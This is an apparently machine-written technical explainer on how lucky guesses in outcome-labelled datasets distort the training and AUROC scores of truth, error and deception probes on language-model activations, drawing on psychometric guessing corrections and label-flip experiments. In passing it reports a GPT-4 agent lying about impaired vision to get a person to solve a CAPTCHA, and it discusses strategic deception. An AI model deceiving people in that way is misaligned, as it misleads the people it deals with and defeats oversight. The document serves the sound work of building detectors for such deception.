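# Lucky guesses in activation datasets labelled by outcome: how far they corrupt truth, error and deception probes, and how to correct for them

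## Probes, outcome labels and lucky guesses

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a language model's text or behaviour from the numbers the model computes internally. Researchers in AI safety train probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones, or honest statements from lies, without relying on the model's statements about itself. Training requires labelled examples, and the easiest labels to collect are often outcome labels, which are based on the final result and not on how the model reached it. For example, a grader compares the model's answer to a question with an answer key and labels it correct or wrong. Some answers labelled correct are lucky guesses, where the model happened to be right without the knowledge needed to answer. Whether a lucky guess is mislabelled depends on what the probe is meant to detect.

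### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studies a fairly small model, with 2.6 billion parameters and activations of 2,048 numbers each. Kirin likens a probe to a stethoscope because it picks up something about the computation from outside, and the model itself may not use that information.

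Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes its activations as it reads and writes text. By contrast, having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their employer, Google DeepMind, now runs probes in public versions of Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks.

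The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and returns the total as a score. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability. For an activation **x**, weights **w** and a constant b, the probability that the example is positive is

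p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + b)).

Training adjusts **w** and b to bring these probabilities closer to the labels by minimising the total loss. An example labelled "correct" adds −ln p to the loss, and an example labelled "wrong" adds −ln(1 − p). A "correct" example adds about 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, but about 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1. The examples whose labels disagree most with the probe's predictions therefore affect the weights most, and some of those labels may be false.

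The other method, the difference of class means, subtracts the average activation of the wrong class from that of the correct class, without any such search. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for the correct class and (1, 1) for the wrong class. The difference between them, (2, 0), is the probe's direction, so only the first number matters. The point halfway between the averages is (2, 1), and a new activation of (2.5, 4) is half a unit past it along this direction, on the correct side. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this halfway point as the boundary between true and false in medical question answering.

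Researchers disagree about which direction is better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression fits all the training activations, so it can separate the classes better where their averages are a poor guide. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a case that favours the averages. If a second feature overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference, and that direction no longer points along truth. Both methods take the labels as given and have no other information about what "correct" should mean.

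The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive examples that the probe correctly flags against the share of negative examples that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, illustrates this with a spam filter. At an AUROC of 1, the filter always ranks a random spam message above a random legitimate one, and at 0.5 it does so half the time, which is no better than chance.

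Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC requires no threshold and depends only on the labels and the order of the scores, so rescaling the scores without reordering them doesn't change it. If a lucky guess is labelled positive in the test set, scoring it high raises a probe's AUROC, regardless of what the probe was built to detect.

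### Truth, error and deception probes

A truth probe should detect whether a model treats a statement as true. Marks and Tegmark trained theirs on statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", which they labelled using geography rather than anything the model did. Their stated aim, however, was to find out what a model believes, and they mostly used simple statements whose truth their models were very likely to know. For a statement about an obscure town, the label "true" may have nothing to do with the model's belief. The cases that matter for safety are those where a model writes something that it internally treats as false. Marks and Tegmark cite an agent based on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have impaired vision. The agent's private notes revealed that lie, and a truth probe would be useful where there are no such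 notes.

An error probe predicts whether the model's answer is right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ask a model questions such as which country the town of Hungerford is in. They record the activation at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything, then let it answer and grade the answer against the key. That grade is the label, so it is an outcome label in the full sense. Their probe is the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. A working error probe could tell a user which answers to distrust, or let a system withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong.

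Deception is harder to probe for, since a false statement may be an honest mistake. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, give the model the same factual statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers supply the statement instead of letting the model write it. They average the activations over the statement, leaving out its last five tokens so that the probe cannot use whether the sentence ends in a truth or a falsehood. They then train a logistic regression to classify which instruction the model was given.

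The label in that training set records an instruction, not an outcome. Outcomes matter when researchers test the probe on statements the model wrote itself, because they must then decide which statements were lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, as distinct from merely being incorrect. Some datasets address the belief part of this problem with a belief check, a neutral question that establishes what the model holds true before anyone labels its statement a lie.

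### The four cells

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers by whether the model knows the answer to the question and whether the particular answer it gave is correct. The table lists the four possible combinations, each with its outcome label and the label it should have under two different targets.

| Cell | Outcome label | Target: "this answer is correct" | Target: "the model knows the answer" |
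|---|---|---|---|
| A. Known and correct | correct | yes | yes |
| B. Known and wrong | wrong | no | yes |
| C. Unknown and correct | correct | yes | no |
| D. Unknown and wrong | wrong | no | no |

Row C is the lucky guess. Outcome labels match the correctness target in every row, but they match the knowledge target only in rows A and D.

Suppose two models must choose whether the Java Trench is in the Arctic, Atlantic, Indian or Pacific Ocean. One has learned that the answer is the Indian Ocean and picks it. The other has learned nothing about the trench and picks at random, so it has a one in four chance of choosing the Indian Ocean. If it does, the grader labels both answers "correct".

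Both labels are right if the probe's target is "this answer is correct". The second label is false if the target is "the model knows" or "the model believes this", because the second model held the Indian Ocean to be no more likely than the other three options. Its guess was not a lie, but labelling it "honest" would imply that the model reported what it held true, and it had no view to report. A third model might wrongly believe that the trench is in the Pacific, have instructions to mislead the user, and answer "the Indian Ocean" for that purpose. A label that equates correct with honest would mark this attempted lie as honest.

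Researchers can easily change what they are probing for without noticing. In the standard setup, which *Masked by Consensus* (2026) defines formally, an answer gets a label y of 1 if correct and 0 if not, and a probe predicts y from the model's hidden states (activations). The paper then uses such probes to look for "privileged knowledge", meaning internal states that help predict correctness, such as whether the model retrieved a fact from memory. A lucky guess gets y = 1 even though the model did not retrieve the fact, so the label is accurate as a record of correctness but false as evidence of retrieval.

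Lucky guesses can also be a problem when the goal is only to predict correctness. When a model does not know the answer, its activations hold no information about which option is right, so a probe can at best learn the odds that a guess is right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues have the model always choose its most probable next token, which removes the randomness of sampling from the labels. The labels still include lucky guesses, because a guess chosen this way can still happen to match the correct answer.

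Gekhman and colleagues worry about the opposite confusion. They want a probe that judges particular answers, but a model's own answers fall mostly into cells A and D, where the two targets agree, because models tend to be right about what they know. A probe trained on those answers may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, and then do poorly at telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Only cells B and C can show which target a probe has learned. Gekhman and colleagues raised this risk as a possibility and did not test for it, but as a precaution they trained only on questions whose answers the model seemed to know.

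How many examples fall in cell C depends partly on the questions. The chance rate is the probability of being right on a question whose answer the model does not know, and it is 25% for a blind pick among four options. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple choice for this reason. Some of their open questions ask for a country or a year, but they judged those ranges broad enough to make random guessing negligible. Gekhman and colleagues are stricter, and count "Which country is [X] located in?" as easy to guess, because there are few countries and the same one is the right answer for many places. The two positions assume different guessers. A blind pick among 200 countries is right one time in 200, but a model that names a large country for every unfamiliar town will do better, by an amount that depends on which towns are in the dataset.

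### Grader mistakes and unlucky errors

Two other faults affect the same labels and need different remedies. One is grader error, where the label misstates whether the answer was correct. A grader that requires an exact match will reject "New York City" if the key has "NYC". Gekhman and colleagues therefore used a second language model to grade every answer that failed the exact match, and checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also reports that its stored labels mark some correct answers as incorrect. Kirin found a less obvious case in a set of school mathematics problems, where the model could write at most 224 tokens per solution and many labels reflected that limit instead of correctness.

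A grader's mistake is a labelling error even if the probe is only meant to detect whether an answer is correct, and better grading or a longer limit removes it. A perfect grader would still label every lucky guess as correct.

The other fault is the unlucky error (cell B), a wrong answer to a question that the model could have answered correctly. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates these errors from wrong answers that come from ignorance. In one of its examples, a Mistral model correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under an ordinary prompt, but answered "Pacific Ocean" under a prompt that asked for factual and precise answers. Outcome labelling puts the second answer in the same class as mistakes made from ignorance. If the target is knowledge, that label is false, as it is for a lucky guess, but it contaminates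 the class of wrong answers instead of the class of correct ones. Designers of tutoring software have long estimated separate probabilities for the same two faults in human students, which they call slips and guesses.

To decide what a model knows, Simhi and colleagues generate six answers to each question. They treat the answer as known if all six are correct and as unknown if none are. They exclude the questions in between because they regard knowledge as a matter of degree. Such questions don't fit any of the four cells either. For example, a model that can rule out the Arctic and the Atlantic, and then picks at random between the other two oceans, will be right half the time, and its correct answers will be due partly to knowledge and partly to luck.

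## Multiple-choice questions: estimating how many correct answers were guessed

Multiple-choice questions make lucky guesses more likely, but also easier to estimate, because the number of options gives a first approximation of the chance that a guess is correct.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy, a set of elementary and middle school science questions. One of their probes uses the activation at the line break after each option to predict whether that option is correct. The paper describes the label once as the option in the answer key and once as the option the model will choose.

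The two definitions agree whenever the model answers correctly. A guess creates no false label if the label records the model's choice, because the model did choose that option. But if the label comes from the answer key, every question the model can't answer adds a positive example that the model had no reason to favour, even when it guesses right.

An error probe trained on the same questions would need one outcome label per question. A century-old formula from educational testing uses such labels to estimate how many of the "correct" answers were lucky guesses. These estimates are calculated from a model of guessing, not measured on a probe.

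### The correction for guessing

Suppose a model either knows the answer to a question and gives it, or knows nothing and picks an option blindly. The known share, K, is the fraction of questions whose answer it knows. The chance rate, c, is 1/k for a question with k options. The model gets all the known questions right and a fraction c of the others, so its accuracy p is

p = K + (1 − K)c.

Solving for the known share gives

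K = (p − c)/(1 − c).

Lucky guesses make up (1 − K)c of all the questions, which equals c(1 − p)/(1 − c). Dividing by p gives the contamination rate, g, the fraction of the correct class that consists of lucky guesses:

g = c(1 − p)/((1 − c)p).

The number of wrong answers gives the same estimate more quickly. Under these assumptions, every wrong answer is a failed guess, and blind guessing among four options produces three wrong answers for every right one. So 300 wrong answers imply about 100 lucky ones. In general, with k options, W wrong answers imply W/(k − 1) lucky ones. Subtracting W/(k − 1) from the number of right answers estimates how many the model got right without guessing. Test designers call this the correction for guessing, or formula scoring.

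The table applies it to sets of 1,000 questions.

| Options | Accuracy | Correct | Wrong | Lucky (estimate) | Known (estimate) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 900 | 100 | 33 | 867 | 4% |
| 4 | 70% | 700 | 300 | 100 | 600 | 14% |
| 4 | 40% | 400 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 2 (true/false) | 70% | 700 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 43% |
| 10 | 70% | 700 | 300 | 33 | 667 | 5% |

The share of correct answers that were guessed depends as much on the model's accuracy as on the number of options. Hard question sets supply the many wrong answers an error probe needs to learn from, but a larger share of their correct answers are lucky. Wong and colleagues do not report how often their models answered ARC-Easy correctly. If accuracy were 90%, about 79 of some 2,130 correct answers (4%) would be lucky. If it were 50%, about 394 of 1,180 (33%) would be.

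Many datasets mix questions with different numbers of options, and using the average number can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose half of 1,000 questions have two options, half have ten, and the model gets 150 wrong in each half. The two-option half then contains about 150 lucky guesses and the ten-option half about 17, or 167 in total. Treating every question as having six options, the average, would give only 60. Applying the formula to each group separately avoids this error.

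Even if the assumptions hold exactly, the estimate is right only on average. *Effect of Chance Success Due To Guessing on Error of Measurement* treats the number of successful guesses as binomial. For 400 blind guesses among four options, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 8.7. When more guesses than expected succeed, fewer answers are wrong, so the estimate falls when it should rise. Its typical error in this example is therefore about 12 lucky guesses, which is small compared with the errors that false assumptions can cause.

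Testers have used the correction since the early 1900s, according to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*. For true/false questions, it reduces to right answers minus wrong answers. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reported mixed results for that version. Two pairs of researchers found it less reliable (less consistent) than counting right answers. A third study found it more valid (closer to what the test was supposed to measure) in four of five examinations with more than fifty questions.

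Frary (2025) explains in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* that human test takers are usually told to leave a question blank if their answer would be a sheer guess among all the options, and otherwise to guess. If they followed these instructions perfectly, no scored answer would be a blind guess.

Language models rarely get the choice to skip a question. The prompt in Wong and colleagues' experiments ends with "Answer: (", which leaves the model to supply a letter. When models answer every question, the correction only rescales their accuracy and can't change their ranking. But for a probe's training labels, the number of lucky guesses matters, not the ranking.

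### Partial knowledge and misconceptions

Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". The psychometrician E. F. Lindquist had similar doubts in the 1950s and proposed replacing the correction formulas with a more realistic, empirical approach. His paper was made available decades later in *Some Notes on Corrections for Guessing and Related Problems* (Lindquist and Hoover, 2015).

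The standard correction undercounts lucky answers when a model has partial knowledge, such as when it can rule out two of the four oceans in the Java Trench question. Suppose it could rule out two options on every question it doesn't know. The chance rate would be 50%, and an accuracy of 70% would imply 300 lucky answers in 1,000 questions, whereas the standard correction gives 100. If it could rule out only one option each time, there would be 150. It would still be wrong to label these answers as known, because the model guessed among the remaining options.

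Misconceptions instead lower the estimate. A model that firmly believes the trench is in the Pacific isn't guessing, so its wrong answer can't be used to estimate how many guesses succeeded elsewhere. If 150 of the 300 wrong answers come from misconceptions, only the other 150 are failed guesses. With four options, they imply 50 lucky answers, or 7% of the correct class instead of 14%.

Both can happen in the same dataset, so the true number could be higher or lower than the standard estimate of 100. Accuracy below the chance rate is one clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. At 20% accuracy on four-option questions, the formula gives an impossible result, with −7% of the answers known. Likely causes include misconceptions and a mistake in the answer key.

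*Procedures in employment psychology* describes an old method of Thurstone's that does not assume a chance rate. It adds C times the number of wrong answers to the number of right ones, where C is a constant, usually negative, chosen to make the scores agree best with an independent criterion. For language models, that criterion could be a smaller set of questions on which researchers have established by other means what the model knows. The fitted constant would then reflect both the model's ability to eliminate wrong options and its misconceptions, at least on similar questions.

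### How language models choose when they don't know

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Wrong Answer Counts* that a language model's choice among the wrong options is related to its ability. If models picked blindly whenever they didn't know the answer, there would be no such relationship. They recorded the probabilities that 189 language models gave to each option on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, without letting the models reason in writing first. They then fitted the nominal response model, a statistical model from educational testing in which the appeal of each option changes with ability.

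This model correctly predicted which option a language model would choose in 67.0% of held-out cases, compared with 64.3% for the best method that ignored how wrong choices vary with ability. By the paper's calculation, knowing which wrong option a language model chose roughly doubles the information a question gives about its ability, compared with knowing only whether it was right.

Some wrong options are more tempting than the right one. Fei and colleagues found that models with partial knowledge were drawn to Saturn in a science question whose answer is the Sun. They counted the wrong options that were the single most likely response at some level of ability, and many recent benchmarks have more than one per question. Misconceptions would produce this pattern, and at those levels of ability the correction may overestimate how many correct answers were guessed. Other wrong options are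 chosen less often as ability rises, which looks more like elimination. The results therefore rule out blind guessing, but they don't show whether the correction is too high or too low for any particular dataset.

Wong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models favour certain labels, such as "A", regardless of the options' content, and that the order and length of the options also affect their answers. A preference for one label needn't change the number of lucky guesses. A model that picks A whenever it guesses will be right on a quarter of those questions, provided A is the correct answer to a quarter of them. If A is the correct answer to 40% of them, the chance rate is 40%, and an accuracy of 70% implies 200 lucky answers in 1,000 questions instead of 100.

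Even with a balanced key, this model's lucky answers would all be A's, so the false labels would fall on a recognisable kind of example instead of being spread evenly through the correct class. Researchers who study noisy labels call this instance-dependent noise, because the error rate depends on the example.

Fei and colleagues tested how much such habits matter by adding them to the nominal response model. Their extended version gives each language model its own position preferences and a fallback pattern, which is a second set of position preferences that gains weight as questions become harder relative to the language model's ability. The full version correctly predicted whether a held-out answer was right 83.95% of the time. Leaving out position preferences reduced this to 83.82%, and leaving out the fallback pattern to 83.80%. Each habit improves the predictions only slightly, perhaps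 because the rest of the response model can partly compensate when one is removed.

To account for position preferences, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, asked each question four times, with every option appearing once in each position, and averaged the probabilities. They tested 18 models on reading, history and economics questions. Most of the models, especially the largest, put almost all their probability on one option, whereas human answers were more spread out. A confident choice is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the answer.

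The models' second choices did not resemble those of human test takers either. Even after Säuberli and colleagues adjusted the models' confidence to match the human data as closely as possible, only a few very large models clearly did better than a baseline that treated all the wrong options as equally attractive, and only on one group of reading questions. Guessing rates estimated from people are therefore a poor guide to how often a language model guesses correctly.

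A third preference is for common words. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. They found a single direction in activation space that encodes how common each token is in ordinary text. Predictions lean further along this direction when the context gives few clues. For example, they lean further after "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the".

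The experiments covered ordinary text, not multiple-choice answers. If the same tendency applies when a model picks a letter, the model would favour the most common letter. If the options are names, it would favour the familiar ones, which could raise or lower the chance rate. The tendency also varies between models. In Llama-3.1-70B it reverses when the context is rich, and common tokens become less likely.

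### The three-parameter logistic model

The correction for guessing gives every question with the same number of options the same chance rate. Item response theory, a branch of educational and psychological testing, instead estimates separate numbers for each question from the answers of many test takers. Its three-parameter logistic model, or 3PL, says that a test taker with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

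P(θ) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The lower asymptote c is the value this probability approaches as the test taker's ability decreases. Psychometricians often call it the guessing parameter. The difficulty b is the ability at which the probability is halfway between c and 1, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises around that point.

If a is 1 and c is 0.25, a test taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 29% if their ability is three units below the difficulty and 96% if it is three units above.

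The 3PL is closely related to the correction for guessing. It uses the equation p = K + (1 − K)c, but replaces the known share K with an S-shaped curve that rises with ability. If c really is the success rate of a guess, the model also gives a contamination rate for each question. For the test taker whose ability is three units below the question's difficulty, 83% of correct answers would be lucky, compared with 20% when ability equals difficulty and 1% when ability is three units above. Correct answers to the hardest questions are therefore the most likely to be lucky.

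A simpler version, the 2PL, sets c to zero, and the 1PL also assumes that all questions discriminate equally. Comparing their fit with the 3PL's shows whether the asymptote helps to describe how language models answer. On Fei and colleagues' data, the 1PL predicted with 80.9% accuracy whether a held-out answer was right, the 2PL with 81.6% and the 3PL with 82.3%, so adding the asymptote improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

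Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted the 3PL to the results of more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks. Their system, ATLAS, uses the fitted parameters to choose informative questions for each new model, and stops once its estimate of the model's ability is precise enough. They then repeated this with the 2PL. For their strictest stopping rule, the table shows how far each version's estimate was from the model's actual accuracy on the whole benchmark, and how many questions it needed on average.

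| Benchmark | Error with 3PL, in percentage points (questions) | Error with 2PL, in percentage points (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2.3 (48) | 4.9 (61) |
| ARC | 3.2 (89) | 6.8 (135) |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 (41) | 3.5 (81) |
| GSM8K | 3.9 (70) | 3.6 (100) |
| WinoGrande | 4.8 (70) | 2.5 (198) |

The 3PL did better on three benchmarks and slightly worse on GSM8K, whose mathematics problems have no answer options. It also did worse than the 2PL, which has no asymptote, on WinoGrande. That is more surprising, because WinoGrande questions have two options, so blind guessing should succeed more often there than on any of the other benchmarks. The comparison is not clean, because the 2PL used almost three times as many questions. Still, it gives little support to the idea that the asymptote improves the model by measuring blind guesses.

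Li and colleagues warn against that reading. They write that, for language models, the asymptote may reflect preferences among answers, the format of the prompt, how the model selects its output, memorised questions or learned shortcuts. For example, if a weak model has memorised a hard question from its training data, that question's asymptote rises even though the model's correct answer is not a lucky guess.

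Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted all three versions to the results of about 100 models on translated mathematics problems with open answers and on translated multiple-choice questions. For each version, they selected the half of the questions that gave the most information about ability. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of questions in both divided by the number in at least one. The 2PL and 3PL selections overlapped by 0.92 on the mathematics problems but only 0.59 on the multiple-choice questions, as one would expect if guessing matters mainly where there are options to choose from.

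Another result from Dhar and colleagues fits that explanation less well. They compared each question's asymptote across languages and found an average rank correlation of 0.36 for multiple choice and 0.35 for open mathematics, where blind guessing almost never works. The asymptote seems to capture some stable property of the questions besides the odds of a blind guess.

The asymptote is also hard to estimate, because only test takers who find a question far too difficult provide much evidence about it, and few test takers find an easy question that difficult. Fei and colleagues note that guessing parameters are usually poorly identified, meaning that quite different values can fit the data about equally well. Dhar and colleagues judged that 100 models were too few to test the guessing parameters of individual questions.

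Even a precise estimate of a question's asymptote would mostly describe weak models, which may be the small ones. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that abilities extracted from benchmark results by standard statistical models often act as proxies for model size. Using the asymptote to clean the labels for a large model's probe therefore assumes that the large model, when it doesn't know the answer, chooses as the small ones do.

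### Careless errors

The correction for guessing also assumes that a model never misses a question whose answer it knows. Simhi and colleagues' Java Trench example shows that this is false, since a change of prompt was enough to make a model give the wrong ocean. Let s be the probability of such a careless error. Accuracy becomes

p = K(1 − s) + (1 − K)c,

and the known share is (p − c)/(1 − s − c). With four options, 70% accuracy and a careless-error rate of 5%, the model knows about 643 of 1,000 answers and gets 611 of them right. It guesses on the other 357 and gets 89 right. Ignoring careless errors gives 100 lucky answers, so the standard correction is somewhat too high.

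Accuracy alone can't separate the two faults, because many combinations of K, s and c give the same 70%. One approach adds a fourth parameter to the 3PL, an upper limit below 1 on the probability of success. In Fei and colleagues' comparison, the extra parameter made almost no difference to the predictions. The average language model in their data may make few careless errors, or the other parameters may already account for them.

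Knowledge-space theory handles both faults differently. Doignon and Falmagne, who founded the theory, object in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015) to summarising a student's competence in one number. They want to find the student's knowledge state, the exact set of problem types the student has mastered. Not every set is possible, because some skills depend on others. Beginning algebra may have 650 problem types and many millions of possible states, but ALEKS, a teaching system based on the theory, can assess a student with 25 to 35 questions.

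A student's answers don't reveal the state directly, so the theory's usual probabilistic form gives each problem type a careless-error probability β and a lucky-guess probability η. A student who has mastered the type answers correctly with probability 1 − β, and one who hasn't answers correctly with probability η. If answers are independent given the state, as this form assumes, the probability of a set of answers is the product of the individual answers' probabilities. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each state given the answers.

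### From rates to single answers

A contamination rate of 14% is the share of correct answers that were guessed, but it doesn't identify which ones. If nothing else distinguishes the 700 correct answers, each has the same 14% probability of being a guess. Removing 100 at random would remove about 14 lucky guesses and 86 answers the model knew, leaving the contamination rate at about 14%.

Item difficulty helps somewhat, because a correct answer is more likely to be a guess if the question was far too hard for the model being tested. *Guessing and Measurement* (Gershon, 1992) discusses a way to use this with the Rasch model, also called the 1PL. Instead of estimating a guessing parameter, testers discard answers to questions that are too difficult for the person. According to a later note to the article, a cut-off near −1 logits works well. At that cut-off, the person's ability is one logit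 below the question's difficulty, and the Rasch model predicts a success rate of 27%, about the same as blind guessing among four options.

The same cut-off could filter a probe's training set, using question difficulties estimated from other language models. It would remove the questions with the highest contamination rates, but also the hard questions whose answers the model did know. Those may be the examples most useful for training a probe to distinguish whether the model knows the answer from whether the question is easy.

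A student's answers to related questions can help estimate whether a particular correct answer was a lucky guess. Suppose nobody masters a hard problem type without first mastering an easy one, and that three states are equally likely: neither mastered, only the easy one, or both. Suppose also that students get a question wrong 5% of the time if they have mastered its type, and guess it right 25% of the time if they haven't. If a student gets both questions right, the probability that the hard one was a lucky guess is 25%. If the student gets the hard one right and the easy one wrong, it rises to 81%.

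This requires knowing which skills depend on which, as in Doignon and Falmagne's theory. Algebra skills depend on one another, but this approach won't work for most trivia, because knowing where the Java Trench is provides almost no evidence of knowing where Hungerford is. For such questions, the extra evidence has to come from the question itself, for example from asking it many times.

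## Deliberately flipped labels: what contamination does to a probe

We can test how much lucky answers harm a probe by taking a dataset with reliable labels, flipping some of them on purpose, and training the same probe at each level of corruption. An estimate of how many answers were lucky isn't enough to determine this. The harm is easy to measure because the original labels are still available, and some of it can also be worked out with a short calculation.

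### Flip experiments

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included deciding whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page and whether an answer to a science question was right. Their probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each prompt. They flipped a random fraction of the training labels, in 11 equal steps from 0 to 0.5, and left the test labels unchanged.

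Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression on the activations with a probe that used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number, called a latent, ideally stands for one recognisable concept. From about 16,000 latents, the probe used the 128 whose averages differed most between the two classes. The researchers hoped that false labels would affect a probe built on a few meaningful latents less than one built on thousands of raw activation values.

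The sparse-autoencoder probe was no better on average at any flip fraction, and its performance fell as the noise increased. One likely reason is that the flipped labels also affect which 128 latents the probe uses. Kantamneni and colleagues plot AUROC against flip fraction but do not list the losses. When half the labels are flipped, they contain no information, so any probe's AUROC should fall to about 0.5 on average.

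*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* tested that end point by shuffling the training labels. With real labels, its probes reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 on medical questions. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers, four models and four writing styles was 0.488. The best layer often did better by luck, reaching 0.62 in one case. Someone who reports only the best of many layers can therefore get a respectable-looking score from meaningless labels.

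Moderate label noise seems to do little harm. *HaluNet* (2025) describes a detector that predicts whether an answer is a hallucination from a language model's internal signals. On reading-comprehension questions answered by Llama3-8B, its AUROC stayed stable when 5–20% of the training labels were flipped, and dropped more visibly at 30%. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports that when real grader mistakes were corrected, the largest change was a drop in one miss rate from 79.7% to 77.9%. Lucky guesses are not grader mistakes, so this result is weak evidence about their effect.

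Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, studied how false labels affect steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The usual steering vector is the difference of class means, calculated in the same way as a difference-of-means probe. They used 800 pairs of responses, with and without a behaviour such as power-seeking, and swapped the labels in up to 40% of the pairs. The vector became much shorter, but its direction barely changed. For most of the behaviours, steering weakened significantly when more than 20% of the pairs were swapped.

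Shortening a vector weakens steering but doesn't change the order of a probe's scores, so the probe's AUROC stays the same. The same noise should therefore harm a difference-of-means probe less than it harms steering.

### What lucky guesses do to the test score

All these experiments corrupt both classes, whereas lucky guesses contaminate only the class labelled correct. The effect of lucky guesses on AUROC is easy to calculate if their activations have the same distribution as those of wrong answers. This is plausible for blind guessing, where the model is in the same state whether or not the guess succeeds.

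Take a probe that has finished training, and let its clean AUROC be the probability that it scores a random known answer above a random answer the model did not know. Now measure its AUROC with outcome labels. With probability 1 − g, the random "correct" answer is one the model knew, and the probe scores it above the wrong answer with the clean probability. With probability g it is a lucky guess. Since lucky guesses look just like wrong answers, the probe then ranks the pair correctly half the time. So

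measured = (1 − g) × clean + g × 0.5,

which rearranges to

measured − 0.5 = (1 − g)(clean − 0.5).

The table applies this formula to contamination rates from the multiple-choice examples, so its numbers are calculated, not measured in experiments on probes. The last column concerns training and is explained below.

| g | Measured AUROC if the clean AUROC is 0.90 | Highest possible measured AUROC | Training data needed, relative to clean labels |
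|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.1 times |
| 14% | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1.4 times |
| 43% | 0.73 | 0.79 | 3.1 times |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 4 times |

Even a perfect detector of knowledge can't exceed the limit in the third column. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) derives a similar limit for a different kind of noise, in which random labels replace a fraction ν of the originals. If the random labels have the same share of positives as the originals, this noise multiplies the distance between the best achievable AUROC and 0.5 by 1 − ν.

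The formula also works in reverse, giving clean = 0.5 + (measured − 0.5)/(1 − g). Suppose a probe scores 0.80 on four-option questions the model answers with 70% accuracy. The standard estimate of g is 14%, which implies a clean AUROC of 0.85. If half the wrong answers are misconceptions, g is 7% and the clean AUROC is about 0.82. If the model can always rule out two options, g is 43% and the formula gives 1.03, which is impossible. A result above 1 means the estimate of g is too high, the lucky guesses don't look like wrong answers, or the measured score was high by chance.

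Careless errors contaminate the other class. Let h be the fraction of the wrong class that consists of questions whose answer the model knew, and suppose these errors have the same activations as known answers. There are now four kinds of pair:

- a known answer against an unknown one, with probability (1 − g)(1 − h), where the probe ranks the pair correctly with the clean probability;
- a lucky guess against a careless error, with probability gh, where the labels are the wrong way round and the probability is 1 − clean;
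- two known answers or two unknown ones, with the remaining probability, where the probe has a 50% chance.

Adding these up gives

measured − 0.5 = (1 − g − h)(clean − 0.5).

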